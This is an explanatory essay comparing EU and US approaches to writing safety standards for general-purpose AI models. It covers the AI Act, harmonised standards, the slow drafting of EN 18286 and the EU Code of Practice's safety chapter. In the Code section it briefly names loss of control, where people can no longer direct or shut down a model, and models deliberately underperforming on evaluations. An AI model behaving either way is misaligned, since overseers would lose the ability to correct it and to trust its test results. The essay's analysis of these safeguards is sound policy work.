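# Who should set safety standards for general-purpose AI: governments or private bodies

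## What a safety standard is and who can write one

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that ran an early version of the ChatGPT chatbot, is an example. By 2024 such models reached hundreds of millions of people directly, and thousands of applications in education, health care, media and finance ran on them, according to *Regulating general-purpose AI*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings. Safety rules for these models are hard to write because nobody knows in advance everything that customers will do with them, whereas engineers writing a rule for a lift or a pacemaker can start from its purpose. A fault in the model can also pass into every product that customers build on it.

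The European Union set binding rules in its AI Act of 2024. The United States relies on a mix of federal testing, company promises and state laws. In both places, the people who write the detailed rules are often not the legislators who passed the law, and some work for the companies the rules cover.

Under the AI Act's definition, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose model must perform a wide range of tasks competently, and developers must be able to integrate it into other systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before release. Because "a wide range" is vague, the Commission, the EU's executive, added a rule of thumb in guidelines of July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point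 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, a model is legally presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, and its developer has extra duties.

Americans more often use the term "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and each law or proposal draws the boundary differently. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the phrase "dual-use foundation model" and set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that this was ten times the European threshold, so European duties reached more models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

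A safety standard is a written statement of what a developer must do, measure or achieve for a model to count as safe enough. Unlike a law, which binds people because a legislature passed it, a standard is binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract gives it force. A test is a procedure that yields a result, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly, and the standard sets what result is good enough. In an audit, someone checks whether the developer did what the standard requires, which may include whether it ran the test properly.

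US federal agencies use a broad definition of a standard, set out in Circular A-119, a set of instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The current version (OMB, 2016) counts definitions of terms, test methods and management practices as standards, along with product specifications, but excludes codes of ethics. It distinguishes performance standards, which set a result and leave the method open, from prescriptive standards, which set the method. A limit on how much a model may help a novice with a pathogen would be a performance standard, while a duty to remove certain papers from the training data would be a prescriptive one. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where they can.

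Conformity assessment is the general term for checking whether a standard has been met. OMB uses it broadly, to include laboratory testing, certification by an outside party and a supplier's own declaration. The AI Act applies the term only to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which are a separate category from general-purpose models.

### Five jobs

A working standard involves five jobs: deciding how much risk is acceptable, writing the technical details, testing, funding the work, and enforcing the standard. One organisation could do all five, but this is rare.

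Deciding how much risk is acceptable means choosing who will bear a danger and for whose benefit, which no measurement can settle. Working out technical details is closer to engineering. OMB leaves the decision on acceptable risk to agencies and says they should consider private standards for such things as test methods and sampling procedures. It also expects agencies to look harder at standards that rest on less objective judgements than at standards that only describe how to measure something. This division is difficult to maintain in practice because setting the pass mark on a test, which looks like a technical detail, also determines how much danger the public will live with.

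Few people would object to a rule that a model must not give serious help with a biological weapon, but nobody can apply it until someone defines "serious", because a biology textbook also gives some help. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names the danger but leaves developers to set the threshold. Its safety chapter, drafted by independent experts, includes biological weapons among the risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. It describes the danger as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do, and puts no number on "significantly". Each developer defines its own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, adds a safety margin and justifies the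 result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The developer also chooses or writes the test, which has to meet quality rules. For example, other researchers should be able to reproduce the result, and it should be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. The developer's own staff run the test. Outside evaluators also take part, or the developer explains why none did. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management. The developer bears much of the cost, because it staffs its own evaluations and, after release, generally has to give outside evaluators free access to the model.

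If the model fails the assessment, the developer has to act first. It may not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable. Depending on the case, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The AI Office can also order its own evaluations and demand corrections. Smith and colleagues note that fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

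Some of the five jobs can also go undone. Under Biden's 2023 order, developers above the threshold had to report the results of any adversarial tests to the government, but they did not have to run any. Officials also had not set a level at which results, such as those about biological weapons, became unacceptable.

### The possible authors

Six kinds of author could write all or part of a safety standard. A legislature can put a requirement directly into a statute and attach penalties. An agency has only the powers the legislature delegates to it, and these vary widely. The AI Office can fine a developer, whereas CAISI, the US federal office that tests frontier models, is part of a standards agency and is not a regulator.

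A standards body is a private organisation whose expert committees agree on technical texts by consensus. ISO works worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC work in Europe. US policy gives preference to such a body only if it is open to interested parties, is balanced enough that no single interest dominates, and has due process and an appeals process. OMB defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, so an objector is entitled to a fair hearing but has no veto.

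A self-regulatory organisation is also private, but an industry funds it, and it both makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is the usual model in proposals for AI. A private certifier checks a developer against a standard and issues a certificate with legal effect. In principle it only applies standards that others have written, but if a standard is vague, the certifier has to fill in the gaps. Finally, developers can write their own standards. Several publish safety frameworks, which are rules for what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them.

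### Two traditions

On 7 May 1985, ministers from the European Community's member states agreed on what they called a new approach to combining the work of governments and private bodies in setting standards. Until then, the Community had tried to harmonise product rules largely by writing technical specifications into directives, often one product at a time. The British trade minister Paul Channon had told Parliament in March that progress was "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

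The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (1985) limits legislators to setting "essential safety requirements" and leaves the technical specifications to standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. These specifications are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product made to a harmonised standard meets the essential requirements, a rule lawyers call the presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is one that a European body has adopted under guidelines agreed with the Commission, with a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard must prove by other means that its product is safe, which under the 1985 scheme meant getting an attestation from an independent body.

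Governments kept a good deal of control. The Commission orders the standards through formal mandates. A member state that finds a product dangerous must restrict it or take it off the market, even if it is certified. A state or the Commission can also challenge a defective standard, which may then lose its legal effect. Ministers also wanted the essential requirements to be precise enough for certification bodies to work from them directly where no standard existed. That condition matters for AI because a vaguer law leaves more of the decision about acceptable risk to whoever writes the standard.

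The 1985 scheme also assumed that a product has a known use. Its basic test was whether a product endangers anyone when properly installed and used for its intended purpose. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, started from the same idea, as the Brookings article recounts. The member states and the European Parliament later extended the text to general-purpose models. The final Act does provide for harmonised standards.

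The US tradition rests on section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which President Clinton signed in March 1996. It requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out policy objectives that the agencies determine. An agency may depart from this where compliance would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reports to Congress every year. The act gave legal force to a policy that OMB had begun in the 1980s with Circular A-119. According to the Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* page, the aim was to move the executive branch from developing its own standards to using other people's. The circular is still in use, as shown by the templates for annual reports on the Department of Energy's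 *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) page.

The duty is looser than it sounds, because OMB treats a private standard as impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's needs or would simply be less useful than another. In one respect, though, the US system gives private authors more power than the European one. An agency can incorporate a private standard into a regulation by reference, which may make a voluntary text compulsory. These rules matter only when an agency has something to regulate or buy, and neither the Act nor the circular gives any agency new authority over AI models.

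The Brookings article refers to an American preference for industry self-governance. That was a fair description of AI policy before 2023, but it is an incomplete account of standard-setting in general, because both the United States and Europe mix public and private authors. American officials decide how much risk is acceptable and can sit and vote on the private committees. In Europe, which is associated with state regulation, private committees have written much of the technical detail of product safety for four decades.

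### Expertise, speed, legitimacy and capture

Four considerations recur in arguments about who should do which of the five jobs, and one is expertise. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build them, and governments have to compete for the rest. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as the model to follow, since it had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well above normal government rates and sending recruiters to California. By contrast, OMB lists reliance on private expertise among the goals of the American policy, along with sparing the government the cost of writing standards itself.

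Speed was already a motive in 1985, and AI developers move faster than lift makers. OMB has agencies review the private standards in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner if safety or new technology requires it. The Code's chairs suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They gave the example of the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed and, by some estimates, will cover hundreds within a few years.

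Democratic legitimacy concerns the right to decide. If a standard settles how much danger the public must accept, the public may expect a say through people it can vote out. The 1985 resolution formally respects this, since only a new directive can change the essential requirements. Standards committees do not answer to voters, and OMB warns that fees and working methods can keep small firms and public interest groups out. Because of copyright, a private standard may also be behind a paywall even after an agency has written it into a regulation. Government authorship does not settle the question of legitimacy, however. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) lists democratic legitimacy among the open questions about the AI Act itself.

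A rule-maker is captured when it serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. This can happen to a government agency or a private body, and the number and power of AI firms affect the risk. The Code's chairs assumed in drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) argues that a few powerful firms are easier for officials to watch than many small ones, but meet the state on more equal terms and may capture it. It adds that the state is the stronger party when there are many small firms, but has more trouble seeing what they are all doing. The paper comes from a Brussels research centre and names Amazon and Microsoft among the members who gave the project support or input.

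## European harmonised standards written by private bodies

The AI Act applies the 1985 division of labour to AI. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, write the technical text. The Act also allows this process for general-purpose models, but so far the Commission has used it only for high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. Those standards are therefore the best evidence of how the process would work for general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC finished the first of them in July 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request. That month the EU postponed the duties the standards support.

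### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission, which lists the parts of the law that the standards must cover and sets a deadline. The request for AI standards also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

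JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who work in separate groups on subjects such as risk management. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees how the Act is carried out. They explain the law to the experts and warn them of faults that would lead the Commission to reject a standard. Unlike American officials on private committees, they have no vote and do not draft.

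Anyone can comment on a draft standard through a national standards body during a public enquiry. The national bodies then take a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the result.

The Commission next decides whether to accept the standard. Its officials compare the text with the Act and the original request, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. For AI, the Commission has chosen to rely on its own staff, including scientists from its Joint Research Centre, rather than hire outside consultants. It can reject a standard but cannot rewrite it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the text matches the law and the drafters followed the procedure.

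If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect until then. Article 40 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*) limits the presumption of conformity to the duties that the standard covers, so a standard on record-keeping would not help a company accused of poor testing. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard after the reference is published, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

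A citation can also change who assesses a product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Where such a product contains high-risk AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or a public substitute for them, covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise it has to pay an outside body to do the assessment. General-purpose models do not go through this kind of certification, so their developers would mainly use the presumption of conformity as a defence if the AI Office questioned their compliance.

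Article 41 lets the Commission write a public substitute for a harmonised standard, called a common specification. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and either no standards body accepted the request or the resulting standard was late, departed from the request or did too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable time. National representatives vote on the Commission's draft. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, companies that follow a common specification get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard, including for general-purpose models.

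The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications on AI and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but that it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. Its stated reason was that the standards process reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. Officials who took over the job would also need enough engineers to write the specifications and keep them up to date, a practical difficulty the Commission did not mention.

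### Three years to the first standard

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act passed, and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. Two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. The committee missed the deadline. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start that month, so even standards delivered on time would have left companies almost no time to apply them.

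By October 2025 the work was late again. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the technical boards of the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. These measures saved time but reduced participation, since fewer people would write the final drafts and the national bodies would lose a second chance to reject them.

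The Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage their work on AI, with Article 17 of the AI Act and found the standard unsuitable. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning a set of internal procedures for keeping their products compliant. Using the ISO standard might have saved time, since CEN has a long-standing agreement with ISO on sharing standards, but the Commission concluded that it had a different overall objective and a different concept of risk. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk well in ISO's sense and still expose job applicants to discrimination.

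JTC 21 therefore wrote its own text, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard took effect about three years and five months after the first request.

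EN 18286 deals with how a provider organises itself, which is probably easier to agree on than how accurate or fair a system has to be. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. The same programme also includes standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the total is a poor guide to how much of the Act the committee has covered.

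The EU's legislators responded to the delays by postponing the high-risk duties. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to begin. It postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the legislators blamed the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up their supervisory authorities.

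The Act did not make the duties depend on the standards, which are voluntary, but the legislators judged that companies could not reasonably be left to comply without them. The postponement suggests that the AI Act's requirements are less precise than the ministers of 1985 had wanted, or at least that applying them directly would have been a greater burden than the legislators would accept. The pace of a private committee therefore helped determine when a public law took effect, although the committee had no power to postpone it and the Commission had a fallback that it chose not to use.

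JTC 21 has not been unusually slow for a European standards body. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the average standard takes six years, and the Commission proposed reforms in October 2026 to cut this to four. The reforms would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clearer rules on when to use common specifications. They would also let companies use interim drafts to help show compliance, and let other standards organisations contribute. Even four years is a long time for general-purpose AI, because developers may release several generations of models in that period.

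### No request yet for general-purpose models

The Act connects this system to general-purpose models through Article 53, which sets duties for all their developers, and Article 55, which adds duties for models with systemic risk. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), developers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. After that, a developer that does not follow the standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Code of Practice is thus temporary and meant to be replaced by a standard from CEN and CENELEC.

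A standard would also give developers more legal protection than the Code does. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The legislators explained that such approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A developer can cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office does not have to presume that the developer complies.

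In November 2025, Luca Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex, in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, that the Commission had not requested a standard on general-purpose models because it wanted to test the Code first. It does not appear to have requested one since. Its 2025 request deals with high-risk systems, and the Commission confirms in its answers on standardisation that the standards now in preparation do too. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request more standards, but these are meant to help companies comply with the high-risk rules and EU product laws at the same time. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the Commission's approach could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. That date is plausible, because a request made in January 2027 would lead to a citation in the middle of 2030 if the process moved at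 the same pace as it did for EN 18286.

There is a good case for waiting, because methods for testing models change quickly and a standard that fixed one too early would give legal protection to companies using an outdated test. A few years under the Code should also show which of its requirements work. But Bertuzzi noted that further advances in the technology could make the eventual standards less relevant too. The delay also prevents the Commission from using its fallback under Article 41, because it cannot write common specifications on a subject before it has requested a standard.

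A request would give JTC 21 a harder task than writing EN 18286. The Code lets each developer set its own threshold for biological risk, but a harmonised standard could not easily do the same if the Commission applied its present checklist. The committee might have to set one threshold for all developers, and so decide how much danger the public should accept. It would also rely heavily on experts in testing from the few companies that would have to follow the standard.

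### Who may write the law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as purely private documents. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had sued a supplier over crushed rock used in a Dublin youth centre where the floors had cracked, and the Irish courts needed to know how to read the European standard for such material. In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference. It added that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text.

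The second case began when Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

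Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied on both rulings in a complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that if the standards are law, the people drafting them should work openly. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also wanted rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

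The Commission holds that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or contributions from experts, because a draft has no legal effect before it is cited. It also argues that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. The Commission may be reading the ruling correctly, but this means the public gains a right to read a standard only when it is too late to influence the text. The public enquiry is an exception, though it comes late in the process and does not reveal who argued for what.

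Outsiders cannot easily tell who dominates the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which published its own research on the subject in 2025, told the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission admitted that it has no official statistics, and the committee's membership list does not give employers. The questionnaire results are behind a login. "Independents" could also include consultants who work for technology companies, and the number of experts in each group is weak evidence of who has the time to write the drafts.

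There is better evidence that groups outside industry have a real role. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU pays for some of this work. Its grants for all standardisation, not just AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a shortage of people who understand it.

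A more balanced committee would still face the objection that some of its decisions are not technical. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that standards bodies have to make discretionary choices about fundamental rights. Suppose a standard has to explain how to check hiring software for bias. Engineers can measure whether the software recommends men and women at the same rate, and whether its predictions are equally accurate for both. Software often cannot pass both tests, and statistics cannot show which matters more. Whoever writes the standard has to choose between two ideas of equal treatment, and voters might expect a legislature or a court to make that choice.

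Defenders of the system reply that elected legislators have already set the essential requirements and that the Commission checks every standard against them. The Parliament and the member states can also object. These controls are real, but they work best when a standard clearly contradicts the Act. If the Act is vague enough to allow either test for bias, a standard could pass with either one.

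The standards bodies defend their work mainly on practical grounds. EVS, the Estonian standards body, argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, including through a dedicated website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But their internal rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

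The Commission defended industry's involvement on the grounds that companies are the main users of the standards and have technical knowledge the committee needs. It said the rules for its own expert groups would not suit JTC 21 because they bar members with conflicts of interest, which would exclude anyone whose company provides AI systems. This is a persuasive argument against banning industry experts, but not against naming their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales of standards.

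The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions, which the Commission is free to decline.

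## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, so developers work from the Code of Practice, which 13 outside experts wrote in nine months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that break it. In December 2026 the Commission was considering its first cases, against two companies that had signed the Code.

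### What the Act fixes

Article 53 covers every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give the AI Office the documents on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. It must also publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect opt-outs from data mining by authors and publishers. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

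The EU AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose AI are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page, developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The article doesn't list specific tests or set an acceptable level of risk, so "mitigate" could mean reducing a risk slightly or almost eliminating it.

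Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that passes the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is presumed to have these capabilities, but its developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to that panel. It must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Public officials therefore decide which companies have safety duties, but the Act leaves most of the content of those duties to a code.

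### Nine months of drafting

The Act gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have a code ready. The Commission appointed the 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, led the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on company governance. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

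The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that this was three weeks before the legal duties began. The code has 40 measures, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

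Participants did not all have the same access to the drafters. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments through a survey, but also mentioned separate workshops for model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since developers would have to run the tests and knew which ones were workable. But they also let companies argue against requirements they merely disliked, with no civil society group present to respond.

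Civil society lost ground on two subjects, discrimination and whistleblowing. The first draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made this optional, and several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested. Under the compromise in the final Code, developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they list possible dangers, but each developer decides whether such a risk is systemic. The third draft also had a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks, but the final text mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture". The chairs saw a gap in the law on whistleblowing. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they asked the AI Office to set up a reporting channel that would protect whistleblowers and let them remain anonymous.

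Developers did not get everything they wanted either. Google complained in February 2025 that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act, but the drafters kept it, with exceptions. They also kept loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final Code, but the drafters merged some of them, so the drop is poor evidence that the Code was weakened.

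Lobbying probably weakened minor parts of the Code, but it is a less convincing explanation for the Code's largest concession to developers, which is letting them set their own limits on risk. The first draft already included this concession. The Act set no limits, and it would have been bold for 13 appointed experts to invent them.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, along with many smaller firms whose models are unlikely to pose systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

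In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

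Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. For example, the Act's preamble allows either internal or independent testing, whereas the Code normally requires both. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. It must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", a phrase that nobody has yet had to define in an enforcement case. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything the Code covers.

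Signatories get a clearer idea of what the Commission expects. It has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, and the Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties it covers. The signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. This should reduce disagreements over vague terms, but it also means the regulator discusses their meaning in a group made up of the companies it regulates.

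Providers that sign the code can still be found in breach of the Act. The opening of the code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

### The safety chapter, step by step

A developer begins by writing a safety framework. The developer must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so, and review it at least once a year. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of danger its models have reached so far.

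**Identifying risks.** Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model

For other dangers, such as major accidents or damage to democratic processes, the developer compiles its own list and decides which are systemic.

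In the analysis step, the developer describes how harm could occur from each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must work at least as hard as a plausible attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, for instance by giving it tools or retraining it. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. But the developer chooses the tests and can express the result as a percentage, a sum in euros or a word such as "moderate", so the AI Office may find it hard to compare different companies' estimates.

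**Acceptance.** The developer then compares its estimates with its own risk tiers. Suppose two companies each find that their model can break into a small firm's network without help, but not into a bank's. One company's tiers treat any unaided break-in as unacceptable, so it has to hold its model back or add safeguards. The other's rule out only attacks on critical infrastructure, so it can go ahead. The two companies may both be following the Code, provided that each has justified its tiers and left what the Code calls an "appropriate" margin for error.

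**Mitigation.** The Code lists safeguards that developers can choose from, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse some requests and releasing it first to vetted users. The chapter is much more specific about protecting the model from theft, with details such as 256-bit encryption and checks every six months on who has access. The defences must at least be designed to withstand attacks by the company's own staff and by a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. These details were probably easier to agree on because developers have their own commercial reasons to prevent theft.

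Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days counts as an adequate search. The exception for unsuccessful searches could matter if few evaluators have both the skills and the independence that the Code requires. The European Commission has been consulting experts on what qualifications to demand. The developer picks the evaluator and has to explain its choice.

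After release, the developer must also give evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms partly offset the developer's control over who tests the model before release.

The developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its scores. The developer must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models. It publishes only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

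Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A developer's report on a model is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore not read the developer's full reasoning until the model is already in use.

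### How heavy is the burden?

In early July 2025, before the final text of the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, complained about the cost of compliance and asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission did not pause the rules for general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the Code within weeks.

The full process requires specialist staff, outside evaluators and much paperwork, some of which the developer must keep for ten years. But the chairs wrote it for a handful of companies that already spend heavily on training their models. Smaller companies can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. A developer does not have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply, and weaker models get exemptions. If the Code were withdrawn, Article 55 would still apply,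 and each company would have to work out for itself what the article requires.

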